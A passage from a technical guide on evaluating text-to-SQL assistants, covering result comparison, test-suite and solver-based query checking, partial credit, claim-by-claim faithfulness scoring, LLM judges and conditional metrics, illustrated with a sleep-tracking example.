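Serrao and colleagues use a language model to match up the columns and ordinary code to do the scoring. Their method, Hybrid-EX, is part of BADGER and has two steps:

1. A model receives the question, both queries and up to 100 rows of each result. It returns a mapping that specifies which columns correspond, which ones identify a row, what type of value each holds and how much numerical error to allow.
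2. Code renames the columns and removes extra ones that the model marked as trivial. It pairs the rows using the identifying columns, such as `Week`, and scores each pair by the share of its other cells that match. A row without a partner scores 0. The final score is the average over the rows.

Two numbers *g* and *p* match if |*g* − *p*| ÷ max(|*g*|, |*p*|) is no more than the tolerance, which is 0.01, or 1%, by default. An average of 80.4 minutes would match a gold value of 80, since the difference is 0.5%, but 81.6 would not. On revenue of $1.23 million, a 1% tolerance allows an error of more than $12,000. That may be fine for a trend chart but not for an invoice, so it makes sense to set the tolerance for each measure and not let the model choose it.

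When no column identifies the rows, the code pairs each gold row with the most similar row still available and divides the total score by the number of pairs. Missing rows therefore don't lower the score, so a result with only three of seven nights, all correct, scores 1.0. The code also reports the number of unpaired rows, and an evaluator should fail any result where that number isn't zero.

Serrao and colleagues tested the method on 150 questions from two clients of Merkle, the analytics company where they work, one in financial services and one in retail. Three of the company's senior data practitioners marked each result as a pass or a fail, and the majority decided. The published rates work out to 92 right results and 58 wrong ones:

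| Comparison | Right results rejected (of 92) | Wrong results accepted (of 58) | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-EX | 17 | 4 | 0.717 |
| The language model's own score | 1 | 24 | 0.621 |
| BIRD's comparison, adapted | 42 | 6 | 0.395 |
| Spider 2.0's comparison, adapted | 68 | 0 | 0.214 |

The comparison adapted from Spider 2.0 never accepted a wrong result, but it rejected nearly three quarters of the right ones. Hybrid-EX agreed with the experts far better than either benchmark's rule did. Its lead over the language model alone could be due to chance (p = 0.245), although the two make very different errors. The language model alone accepted 24 of the 58 wrong results, so it would be a poor choice for a team that wants to keep wrong figures from users.

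The test has some limits. Serrao and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves and ran them on saved results, and the data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The annotators also saw both queries, so their verdicts may partly reflect intent. The model can produce a different mapping each time, which may change the score of an identical result. Saving the mapping with the score makes the score reproducible.

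### Wrong queries that pass

A better way of comparing two results can't reveal an error that doesn't change the result on the test data. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a paper on SQL that calls AI models, describes a generated query that left out a required command to remove duplicates. The query passed because the database had no duplicates at the time. Similarly, the watch's original readings don't reveal the second-device fault, because the average stays at 80.

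One remedy is to run both queries on several databases. In 2020, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, automated this for Spider, the predecessor of Spider 2.0:

1. For each gold query, software writes "neighbour" queries that differ in one detail. It changes a number, a comparison sign or a column, or drops part of the query.
2. It fills databases with random values, and adds values from the gold query and close variants of them.
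3. It keeps a database only if the gold query and some neighbour return different results on it, and no database kept so far has separated those two.
4. A generated query passes only if it matches the gold query on every database kept.

For the sleep question, neighbours might start the period on 22 November, include 3 December or drop the device filter. The suite would then need sleep records for 22 November and 3 December, and a second device with different readings. Someone building test data by hand can use the same list of small changes to decide which rows to add.

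Spider's original databases failed to separate 5% of the neighbours from the gold query. With 1,000 random databases per schema, that share fell to less than 1%. Zhong and colleagues then rescored 21 systems. Accuracy was 6.5 points higher on average on the original databases than on the test suites, and 11 points higher for the hardest questions. Those systems are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The method was practical even then. Running the gold queries on the test suites took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

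Random data can also cause false fails, because they can break rules that hold in the real world. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a table of basketball games that records the winner and the scores. Random data may mark the team with fewer points as the winner, so two sensible queries return different results. Random sleep data could similarly break the rule that no night can be later than "today".

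A smaller change to real data may be enough to expose differences between queries that return the same result. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) swapped two values within one column and reran pairs of queries from AmbiQT, a benchmark that gives two competing queries for each ambiguous question. Of 1,206 eligible pairs, 424 (35%) returned matching results before the swap but not after it. The queries in each pair differ in meaning by design, so the 35% isn't an error rate for ordinary tests.

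A swap would also work for the two devices. Swapping their Monday readings gives the mattress sensor 76, 90 and 70 minutes and lowers its average to 78.7. The average over both devices stays at 80, so the query without a device filter now fails.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Changing the data at random may miss the one case that matters. Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt to search for that case directly. Their own example has a table *R* with a column `id` that holds whole numbers, and two queries:

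```
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

On a table with the ids 1, 3 and 4, both queries return 3 and 4, so execution accuracy treats them as equal. SpotIt starts with a table of one row whose id is an unknown number *x*. The first query returns the row if *x* > 1, and the second returns it if *x* > 2. Their results differ only if *x* is greater than 1 but no greater than 2, and the only whole number in that range is 2. On a table with that single row, the first query returns 2 and the second returns nothing.

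For longer queries, SpotIt translates both queries and the condition "the results differ" into one logical formula. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a database, and SpotIt runs both queries on it to confirm that their results differ. If the solver finds no solution with one row per table, SpotIt allows two rows, and so on up to a limit, five in the main experiments. The search is called bounded because of this limit, and if it finds nothing, the queries could still differ on a larger database. Small tables were enough for most cases, and raising the limit above three rows found few more differences.

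Klopfenstein and colleagues applied the search to ten text-to-SQL methods on BIRD's development set, looking for a separating database whenever a generated query had passed the ordinary test. In their introduction, they report that measured accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. Their results table shows falls of 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points for the search alone, and 10.2 to 14.3 points when they also tried every database found for one method on the others. With that addition, the top method, CSC-32B, dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth.

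Wrong generated queries explain less than half of that fall. The researchers read a random sample of 50 cases in which SpotIt had separated a CSC-32B query from the gold query. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was at fault in the remaining 64% or so. If the sample is typical, wrong generated queries account for only about 3.5 of the 13.5 points that CSC-32B lost, although with 50 cases the figure could easily be 2 or 5.

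The gold query was even more often wrong when every method disagreed with it. On 36 questions, all ten methods passed BIRD's test, but SpotIt then found a difference between each of their queries and the gold query. The gold query was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the methods made real mistakes in only two. One faulty gold query was meant to exclude two codes for a normal laboratory result but excluded only one. It still returned the right patient's date of birth on BIRD's data, so the error didn't show in the result.

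Because BIRD's gold queries contain so many errors, SpotIt is better for finding cases to review than for producing a final score. Its small databases make review easier, since a person can see in a few rows why two queries differ. A team can also keep the useful databases and run later versions of the pipeline on them.

The tool handled 94% to 97% of the BIRD query pairs it was given, but only 51% to 61% of those from the part of Spider 2.0 that Klopfenstein and colleagues tried, mainly because it doesn't support functions that rank rows or compare each row with its neighbours. It also doesn't support KQL, only SQL. For the sleep assistant, the practical substitute is a handful of altered copies of the data.

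### When the right answer is no rows

Hybrid-EX gives a full score of 1.0 when both results are empty, so on a question about missing data it also passes a query that returns nothing by mistake. Zeng and colleagues warn that this happens often when test data are sparse, because many wrong queries then return nothing.

A user who had no sensor until later might ask "How did I sleep on 1 March?" One faulty query looks for "mattress sensor", but the table has a capital "M" and KQL's `==` is case-sensitive. Another reads the date as 3 January. Both return no rows, as a correct query would, so they get D = 1. The paired question described earlier, with the same wording but a date that has records, can expose such faults. However, the model has to write a new query for it and may get that one right.

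A planted row tests the original query again. The evaluator makes a second copy of the data, adds a mattress-sensor record of 65 minutes for 1 March, and reruns both the generated query and the gold query:

| Query for 1 March | Frozen copy | Copy with the planted row | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No rows | 65 | 1 |
| Device name in lower case | No rows | No rows | 0 |
| Date read as 3 January | No rows | No rows | 0 |

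The query passes only if its result matches the gold result on both copies. The written answer should still come from the frozen copy, where the correct response is that there are no records.

The planted row also helps check the gold query. Zhong and colleagues found one in Spider that selected cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000. No number lies in that range, so the query returns nothing on any database, and a test suite can't distinguish it from other queries that always return nothing. Every gold query should therefore return at least one row on at least one copy. Martín-Abellán and Kröll inspected each gold result to make sure it contained rows, which avoids the problem but excludes questions about missing data from the test.

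Treating every empty result as an error doesn't work either. *Memo-SQL* (2026) describes a competing system that generated several queries, chose among them by a vote on their results and discarded any that returned nothing. But a correct query can return no rows, for example when no customers of a shop's new service have spent more than 1,000 on electronics. For the March question, such a system would choose a query that returned another night's data, if it had generated one.

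The comparison also needs a rule for nearly empty results. One query may return no row, while another returns one row with a null, the database's marker for a missing value. SpotIt ignores this difference, and an evaluator of the sleep assistant could do the same, since both results mean that there are no data. A zero is different because a query that adds up the minutes of deep sleep for 1 March may return 0, and the user would then read that they had no deep sleep that night.

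### Partial credit

Execution accuracy gives the same zero to a result with one extra column and to a result with nothing right in it. Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026), in *SQLMorph*, propose scores that count cells, the individual values in a table:

- Precision = matching cells ÷ all cells in the generated result
- Recall = matching cells ÷ all cells in the gold result

F1 combines precision and recall as it does for clauses. Low precision suggests that the query returned too much, and low recall suggests that it left something out. The evaluator chooses how to match columns, whether to give credit for partly matching rows, and whether extra columns lower precision.

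The gold result for the sleep question has four cells: two week labels and two averages. The table below matches columns by name, requires complete rows and penalises extra columns:

| Generated result | Strict match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both averages, plus a column with the number of nights | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| This week's average only | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
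| (b) 34 for this week, 70 for last week | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The averages swapped between the weeks | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If partly correct rows also earn credit, the score for fault (b) rises to 0.75 because three of its four cells are right. The score for the swapped averages rises to 0.50 because both week labels still match, although the user would get the opposite of the right answer.

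Malekpour and colleagues tested the scores by adding one error at a time to BIRD's gold queries. Raising a query's row limit lowered precision by 76 points and didn't change recall. Lowering the limit reduced recall by about 60 points and hardly changed precision. Removing a query's filters lowered recall by 54 points as well as lowering precision, although the unwanted rows this adds should mainly affect precision. Recall probably fell because many queries return a count or an average, and extra rows change that figure instead of appearing in the result. Most questions to the sleep assistant have this kind of answer, so a low score would often not identify the fault.

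They also looked at 410 BIRD questions that CHESS, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL had all failed. Some failures were near misses. For example, one question asked for the names and street addresses of certain schools, and MAC-SQL returned both for the right schools but added the city and postcode, which gave it a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. Most failures were much worse. With columns matched by name, the systems recovered on average only 16% to 21% of the gold cells. CHESS and DIN-SQL had almost the same F1 (18.4%), but when software matched columns by meaning, DIN-SQL scored 17.2% and CHESS 15.1%. Partial scores should therefore be reported with the matching options used.

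Some partial scores don't keep rows together, which can hide serious errors. In *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL*, Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues (2025) compare each column's values separately. They argue that a model can often write a useful answer from four of the five expected rows, and their score gives such a result 0.89 if all the values are different. But the swapped result for the sleep question would score a perfect 1.0, because one column still has both week labels and the other still has 80 and 70.

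A middle way is to give partial credit only when a result's sole fault is extra columns. Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, give no credit to a result with the wrong number of rows or a missing column. If the result contains everything it should, they multiply its score by the share of its columns that were needed to answer the question. They reason that a user can delete a column in seconds, while rerunning a query on a very large database costs time and money.

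A language model can usually ignore an extra column in a result, but a program that takes its figure from a fixed position may take the wrong one. The scoring rule in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) ignores column names but fails any result with an extra column, because someone who reads the second column could get the wrong business figure.

For the sleep assistant, D should remain a yes-or-no score. Half of a comparison is no use to someone who wants to know whether their sleep improved. An average F1 of 0.8 could also mean either that every result had a harmless extra column or that a fifth of the results were completely wrong. The rule for D can allow extra columns, and the evaluator can record precision and recall for each failed question to help people repair the query.

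## Scoring the written answer

A pipeline can return the right rows and still mislead the user in its written answer. The faithfulness score (F) should catch this, but it is easy to confuse three questions: whether the answer matches the returned data, whether it covers what the user asked for, and whether the user ends up with correct information.

### Faithful, complete and right

These four answers to the deep-sleep question come apart on those three points:

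| Database returns | User reads | Claims match the returned data | Complete | Right for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 70 | Up 10 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80 and 70 | You averaged 80 minutes a night this week | Yes | No | No |
| 80 and 70 | Down 10 minutes | No | Yes | No |
| 34 and 70 | Down 36 minutes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last answer is the version of fault (b) that divides by seven. It passes F because it faithfully reports wrong data, but the user now believes that their sleep has got worse when it has improved. A team that published only its faithfulness score would count this answer as a success, so teams also have to report end-to-end correctness. Serrao and colleagues also count the opposite case, a correct query followed by an invented trend, as a failure.

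The second answer contains nothing false, but it leaves out the comparison. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, also notes that an answer can be fully supported by its sources and still omit items the question required.

The test record for the sleep question requires the answer to state the direction and size of the difference. To score completeness, an evaluator can fill in these two facts from the returned data, so an answer based on 34 and 70 is complete if it reports a fall of 36 minutes. To score end-to-end correctness, they can fill them in from the gold result, so a correct answer must report a rise of 10 minutes.

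In the four-score scheme, it makes sense to give F = 1 only if the answer's claims match the returned data and no required fact is missing. The evaluator should note which check failed, since missing facts and invented ones need different fixes.

End-to-end correctness is also worth checking directly, because two errors can cancel out. If a query swaps the weeks and the model then reverses the direction of the change, the user reads the correct answer, "up 10 minutes", even though D and F are both 0.

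### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose that the model writes: "You averaged 80 minutes of deep sleep a night this week, down 10 minutes from 70 last week." An evaluator can check it as follows:

1. Collect the question, the query, the full result and the meaning and unit of each column. Leave out the gold result, so that nobody marks an accurate report of wrong data as unfaithful.
2. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact. The prompts in *SciLens* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims against tables, separate central claims, which a table can confirm, from background claims such as explanations and definitions.
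3. Match each claim to a cell, or write out the calculation that supports it. *SciLens* requires this for averages, ratios and differences.
4. Check the direction, the unit and the period, as well as words such as "only", "every" and "highest". The period may appear only in the query's filters, which is why the evaluator needs the query.
5. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to decide from the data. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) uses these three verdicts and reserves the last for cases where the table lacks the necessary figures.
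6. Go through the list of required facts and look for each one in the answer.
7. Apply the pass rule.

For the example, steps 2 to 5 produce this record:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The figures are minutes of deep sleep a night | The column `AverageDeep` and its description | Supported |
| This week's average is 80 | The cell for "this week" | Supported |
| Last week's average is 70 | The cell for "last week" | Supported |
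| The averages differ by 10 | 80 − 70 = 10 | Supported |
| This week's average is lower | 80 is more than 70 | Contradicted |

Whether this answer passes depends on the pass rule. Serrao and colleagues have a model split the answer into claims and verify each one, and they call an answer faithful if the data support at least 80% of its claims. Four of the five claims here are right, so the answer passes, even though it tells the user the opposite of the truth. Padding also makes it easier for an answer to pass, because each extra true claim raises the proportion that the data support.

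A stricter rule avoids both problems. It sets F = 1 only if the data support every central claim and contradict no claim, and the answer states every required fact. The evaluator then needs a policy for background remarks. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* instructs its judge not to let an unverifiable side clause override a supported main claim. Under that policy, the sleep assistant could write "up 10 minutes because you drank less coffee" and pass, although it has no coffee records. An answer should fail if it gives an unsupported cause for the user's own results, but a general remark that sleep varies from night to night can pass with a note.

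The judge can score several qualities in one model call. Serrao and colleagues do this for faithfulness, four qualities of the writing and the handling of multi-part questions. On 50 test cases, the scores differed from those of separate calls by less than 0.03 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, and the evaluation took about 65% less time. This comparison doesn't show whether either set of scores is accurate.

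### What code can check

Code is cheaper than a judge and gives the same verdict every time. It can handle most numerical claims, while a judge or a person has to interpret the wording:

| Check | Code | Judge or person |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | Match each number to a cell, allowing for rounding and units | Decide what a number refers to in an unclear sentence |
| Differences | Recompute the size and sign | Interpret phrases such as "slipped back" |
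| Lists | Look for every returned name in the answer | Decide whether a summary is acceptable |
| Periods | Compare stated dates with the query's filters | Interpret "lately" |
| Causes and advice | – | Decide whether the data support them |

If the database returns 75 and the assistant writes "1 hour and 15 minutes", a check that searches for "75" will wrongly flag the answer. Rounding needs a limit. The claim-verification instructions accept "5" for 4.8, which would be harmless for hours but not for a medicine dose.

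Answers are easier to check when the query does the calculations. Lee and colleagues limit their model to interpreting the question and explaining retrieved facts, because a model that does arithmetic may present invented patterns as real. If the sleep query also returned the change, +10, code could look for that figure in the answer and check that its sign matches the word "up" or "down".

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) builds the check into the product. The model links each number it writes to an entry in a trusted source, and code compares the two before the user sees the answer. The display marks matching numbers as verified, flags mismatches, and leaves numbers without a link unmarked. This would catch a miscopied total, but a sentence containing a verified 10 can still report an increase as a decrease, so the wording around the number needs its own check.

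### How well models report tables

Scores for answer-writing depend heavily on the size of the query result. In *Can LLMs Narrate Tabular Data?*, Singh, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Oracle tested this step by running BIRD's gold queries and giving the models the resulting tables. Any difference between table and answer therefore came from the answer-writing step.

NLR-BIRD is a set of 1,468 reference answers to BIRD questions. People either wrote each answer or corrected a language model's draft. The set leaves out results whose rows and columns add up to 500 or more.

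For the test, the researchers chose 165 questions, spread evenly over three sizes of result, and had four models answer each one. They left out results with a single value as too easy. People then marked the 660 answers as right or wrong. A right answer had to include all the relevant information, add nothing that the data couldn't support, and be readable. These are the shares of answers that people accepted:

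| Rows plus columns | Phind-CodeLlama 34B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 80% | 87% | 89% | 91% |
| 10–49 | 60% | 77% | 83% | 62% |
| 50–499 | 52% | 57% | 59% | 30% |
| All | 65% | 75% | 78% | 63% |

GPT-4o was the best of the four on the smallest tables and the worst on the largest. Some of that drop reflects poor formatting rather than wrong facts. On large results, GPT-4o often changed its layout halfway through an answer and inserted line breaks at random, and the annotators could reject an answer for poor readability. The overall row also depends on the mix of sizes. About 62% of the questions in NLR-BIRD return a single value, so accuracy on the full set would probably have been higher.

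Missing information was the most common fault. For one question, the database returned the websites of three schools, but the answer gave only one and called it "the webpage". For another, the database returned three release dates and the model reported one. Some answers added an interpretation instead. GPT-4o wrote that a bank client was "doing well with payments" because the account had the status "A", although nothing in the table explained that code.

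All four models are old, but newer systems have trouble with large tables too. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) tested a deployed agent that searches for flights. Across lists of different lengths captured on different dates, the share of right answers fell from 75–100% on the smallest tables to almost zero beyond about 74 rows. Accuracy collapsed in the same way in a controlled experiment, where the researchers took lists of 112 to 198 flight results, asked for afternoon departures, and varied only how many rows from the top of each list they gave the agent.

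The flight agent had to filter the rows itself. A text-to-query pipeline leaves filtering to the database, so a model that only reports rows may do better. A second route, which bypassed the model's rewriting of the table, was right in 238 of 240 cases. A pipeline can still benefit from this remedy by showing a long result as a table and having the model write only a short introduction.

A written answer can misreport even a small result. The agent in the Chicago experiments miscopied single numbers in 2026. An evaluator should therefore include results of several sizes and report F separately for each size.

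### How Combo-Eval saves judge calls

Singh and colleagues also used the human marks to test automatic scoring methods. Their own method, Combo-Eval, starts with the share of the reference text's words that also occur in the answer, a measure called ROUGE-1 recall:

Word overlap = reference words found in the answer ÷ all words in the reference

Answers with very high or very low overlap get a verdict at once, and an LLM judge reads the rest. The thresholds depend on the reference text, which can be a human-written answer or, when none exists, the question and the returned data:

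| Reference text | Wrong without a judge | Right without a judge | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answer | Above 0, up to 0.10 | Above 0.90 | 61% |
| Question and returned data | Above 0.05, up to 0.10 | Above 0.87 | 24% |

Answers whose overlap falls below the "wrong" range also go to the judge, perhaps because a short answer can be right without repeating much of the reference.

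The shortcut has a serious weakness for comparisons. The reference answer to the sleep question could be "You have averaged 80 minutes of deep sleep a night so far this week, up 10 minutes from last week." If the model writes the same sentence with "down" instead of "up", 19 of the 20 words match, an overlap of 0.95, so Combo-Eval passes fault (d) without a judge reading it. A miscopied digit can pass in the same way. Word overlap is more informative for BIRD, whose results often contain lists of names. For other questions, the evaluator should run the code checks on figures and direction before the overlap test.

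With GPT-4o as the judge, the three methods performed as follows:

| Method | Wrong answers caught, human-written reference | Right answers passed | Wrong answers caught, returned data only | Right answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with one threshold | 47% | 90% | 50% | 84% |
| LLM judge | 66% | 93% | 50% | 96% |
| Combo-Eval | 71% | 89% | 55% | 94% |

Combo-Eval caught slightly more wrong answers than the judge alone but also rejected slightly more right ones. Singh and colleagues computed one F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers, then averaged the two. With a human-written reference, Combo-Eval scored 80.9 and the judge alone 80.7, so Combo-Eval's main benefit was needing fewer judge calls. Smaller judges gained more from it. GPT-4.1 nano's score rose from 75.7 to 82.0, while the score of Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest judge with a human-written reference,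 fell from 84.6 to 83.9.

These results may make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers set the thresholds on GPT-4o's answers and tested them on the other three models' answers to the same questions. The human marks are also uncertain, since the annotators agreed in 83.3% of cases.

The two right-hand columns of the table matter most for scoring F on live traffic, where nobody has written a reference answer. In those columns, the judge missed half of the wrong answers, so it passed 75%, 86% and 89% of the three models' answers, while people accepted 65%, 75% and 78%. The judge ranked the models correctly but overstated each pass rate by about ten points. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, did nearly as well as a judge without a human-written reference as with one (82.1 against 82.7), so the choice of judge matters more when no reference exists.

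### Why judges overlook missing facts

Since missing information is so common, a judge that can't detect it will be too lenient. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes that AI systems draft from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one that contained a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with 0.5 being chance. Eight judge designs achieved 0.79–0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 on missing ones.

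A medical conversation is longer and messier than a table of query results, so the gap may be smaller for database answers. But *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could find what had been removed from a text, and they performed poorly even on this simple task. Fewer omissions made the task harder, so an evaluator may struggle to detect one dropped row. Models did much better when placeholders marked the omissions.

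A list of required facts has a similar effect. The evaluator asks, "Does the answer state whether deep sleep rose or fell?" instead of asking whether anything is missing, so the judge looks for something specific. For a question that calls for a full list, code can generate the required items from the returned rows.

A language model shouldn't write the list of required facts alone. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write answer keys and test suites in a single attempt, without extended reasoning. These models mostly erred by leaving items out, and models checking keys and suites detected planted extra items six to seven times more often than planted omissions. If a model leaves a fact off the list, a second model will probably not notice, and every answer that omits it will then pass.

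The judge also needs to see enough of the result to check the answer, including at least the total number of rows. In the Chicago experiments, the judge saw at most 20 rows and 700 characters, without the total row count. If a query finds 14 short nights and the assistant reports 10 because it received only 10, the answer is unfaithful to the full result. The evaluator should mark F = 0 and record the row limit as the cause.

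### Ratings from 1 to 5

Many evaluations replace yes-or-no checks with a rating scale. Martín-Abellán and Kröll rated OpenMeter's written answers from 1 to 5 on groundedness (whether every claim can be traced to the query result), relevance (whether the answer addresses the question fully and directly) and coherence (whether it is consistent and flows logically). The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated each answer three times, and the researchers took the middle score. Four experts, who didn't know which version had produced an answer, rated a subset. These are the averages for the full multi-agent version:

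| Quality | Small model: judge | Small model: experts | Large model: judge | Large model: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 4.13 | 4.41 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Relevance | 4.51 | 3.80 | 4.74 | 4.11 |
| Coherence | 4.52 | 3.86 | 4.91 | 4.05 |

The judge gave higher scores than the experts for relevance and coherence but lower scores for groundedness. Martín-Abellán and Kröll think it penalised remarks based on OpenMeter's store of expert knowledge because the query result couldn't confirm them. Adding that knowledge to the basic multi-agent version lowered the judge's groundedness rating from 4.51 to 4.21 with the small model and from 4.64 to 4.29 with the large one. A scoring guide should therefore specify whether background knowledge counts as evidence.

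The judge and the experts would also have led the team to different conclusions about the design. With the small model, the judge scored the multi-agent version clearly higher on how well its answers were grounded than the single agent with retries (4.13 against 3.67), while the experts gave both versions 4.41.

The experts barely agreed with each other. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for ratings that are close, was 0.04–0.11 for groundedness and no more than 0.01 for relevance. Martín-Abellán and Kröll blame the subjectivity of rating text on a scale. The high average ratings may also lower kappa, because chance agreement is high when most ratings are 4 or 5. Either way, these ratings are too unreliable to serve as the standard for validating a judge or to settle a small difference between two versions.

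An average rating can also hide serious errors. Rao and colleagues set a target of at least 4 out of 5 for their answers. A pipeline would reach it even if a quarter of its answers contradicted the data and scored 1, as long as the rest scored 5. Their scale is also ambiguous about how to score fault (d). A 2 is for a conclusion that the rows don't support and a 1 is for an answer that contradicts them, so "down 10 minutes" could get either.

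Their own results show why specific checks are more useful. One version of the agent had an average rating of 2.75 in the first two runs and 4.03 in the last three. The ratings alone don't show why they rose, but the increase came when the copying errors stopped. In the first two runs, only 8 of 44 single-number answers repeated their number exactly. From the third run on, all single-number answers did.

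### Answers to empty results

When a query returns no rows, a faithful answer states that no records were found, as the sleep assistant does with "no records exist". But if the result is empty because of a broken filter, the same reply misinforms the user, even though it matches the result.

Suppose that the user asks about Monday night, which the mattress sensor recorded, and the query misspells the device's name. These are the possible outcomes for that question and for similar ones:

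| What happened | User reads | F | Right for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records exist, and the query is correct | No records exist | 1 | Yes |
| Records exist, but a bad filter removed them | No records exist | 1 | No |
| The query returned no rows | You had no deep sleep | 0 | No |
| The query failed to run | No records exist | – | No |

In the second case, D = 0 identifies the problem if the gold result contains Monday's record. The third answer fails F because a lack of records is not evidence of how the user slept.

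The last case falls outside F, but the reply is still false because the pipeline never completed a search. An accurate reply would be that the search failed. Rao and colleagues automatically give false replies of this kind the lowest rating. In the four-score scheme, the evaluator can leave F blank and record the misleading message separately.

Rao and colleagues' scale also gives the lowest rating to an answer that reports no results when data exist. A judge that sees only an empty result can't determine whether the data exist, so applying this rule requires the gold result.

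The wording of the answer can help users notice a bad filter. "I found no mattress-sensor records for Monday 30 November" includes the device and date the pipeline searched for, so a user who wore only the watch that night, or who meant a different Monday, can correct the search. For questions of this type, the evaluator can require the answer to include both facts.

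## Computing and reporting conditional scores

Once every question has its marks for R, I, D and F, the evaluator has to turn them into rates, and each rate depends on which questions go into its denominator. Suppose that a team tests the sleep assistant on 200 questions, and that people score intent and faithfulness. The assistant writes a query for every question. The invented results are:

| Query outcome | Questions | Intent matches | Answer is faithful |
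|---|---|---|---|
| Right data | 150 | 141 | 144 |
| Wrong data | 30 | 6 | 27 |
| Did not run | 20 | 14 | – |
| Total | 200 | 161 | 171 |

### From counts to rates

Four rates use all 200 questions as the denominator. The executable query rate is 180 ÷ 200 = 90%, intent match is 161 ÷ 200 = 80.5%, and execution accuracy is 150 ÷ 200 = 75%. In 144 cases the data were right and the answer reported them faithfully, so end-to-end correctness is 144 ÷ 200 = 72%.

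The conditional scores have smaller denominators. Data correctness over the queries that ran is 150 ÷ 180 = 83.3%. Faithfulness is 171 ÷ 180 = 95% over the queries that ran, and 144 ÷ 150 = 96% over those that returned the right data.

Some of these rates multiply to give end-to-end correctness:

(180 ÷ 200) × (150 ÷ 180) × (144 ÷ 150) = 0.90 × 0.833 × 0.96 = 0.72

Each denominator after the first is the previous fraction's numerator, so the middle numbers cancel and leave 144 ÷ 200. The rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each fraction covers only the questions that passed the earlier steps.

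The 95% faithfulness rate, which Lee and colleagues define as M4, is the wrong last factor because its 171 passes include 27 answers that faithfully report wrong data, none of which gave the user a right answer. Using 0.95 gives a product of 0.7125, or 142.5 questions out of 200, when the true figure is 72%, or 144 questions. The error is small here only because the assistant is almost as faithful to wrong data as to right data. If it had misreported all 30 wrong results, faithfulness over the queries that ran would have dropped to 80% and the product to 60%, but the true figure would still have been 72%.

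Intent match doesn't belong in the product either. Multiplying by 0.805 as well would lower the result to 58%, because it would penalise many failures twice and reject right answers from queries that missed the intent. The intent counts are more useful as a cross-check on the data. Among the running queries, 141 of the 147 that matched the intent (96%) returned right data, as did nine of the 33 that didn't match (27%). The evaluator should review those nine queries and the six that matched the intent but returned wrong data.

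The team may also want to know how far users can trust the answers they receive. If the assistant reports an error whenever a query fails, users receive 180 answers, of which 144 (80%) are right. The 72% figure is lower because it also counts the questions that got no answer.

Evaluators who generate several queries per question have to decide whether to pool all the queries or average the scores for each question. *SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates ten queries per question and defines "conditional execution accuracy" as the share of running queries that return the right result. It calculates this share for each question, using zero if none of the ten queries runs, and averages over the questions. Suppose all ten queries run and are right for one question, only one query runs and is right for a second, and no query runs for a third. The average over the three questions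 is 67%, but the pooled rate is 11 of 11, or 100%. The zero puts some execution failures back into a score meant to exclude them, so a report needs to state which method it used.

### Why a better system can have a lower conditional score

A conditional score covers only the queries that passed an earlier stage. A change that lets more queries pass also changes which queries are scored, and the added ones are often harder. The score can then fall even though the system returns more correct results.

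In Martín-Abellán and Kröll's tests of OpenMeter, the smart-meter system, a retry loop raised the overall share of correct queries but lowered the share correct among those that ran. The loop allowed their small single-agent version up to two new attempts after a database error. With the loop, 68.6% of queries ran and 36.3% returned the right data under the relaxed comparison. The published gains from the loop are 22.4 and 8.2 percentage points, so the rates before any retries were 46.2% and 28.1%. Correctness among running queries therefore fell from about 61% (28.1 ÷ 46.2) to 53% (36.3 ÷ 68.6). Martín-Abellán and Kröll do not report the earlier rates, the ratios or the counts below, which are calculated from their published figures.

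Five runs of 49 questions produced 245 outputs:

| Outputs | Number | Right data before retries | Right data after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran at the first attempt | 113 | 69 | 69 |
| Ran only after a retry | 55 | 0 | 20 |
| Never ran | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 245 | 69 | 89 |

The loop left the 69 correct results unchanged and added 20 more. But only 36% of the 55 queries it got to run were correct, compared with 61% of the 113 that had run without it, so the share of running queries that were correct fell to 53%. This share falls whenever the newly running queries are correct less often than those that already ran.

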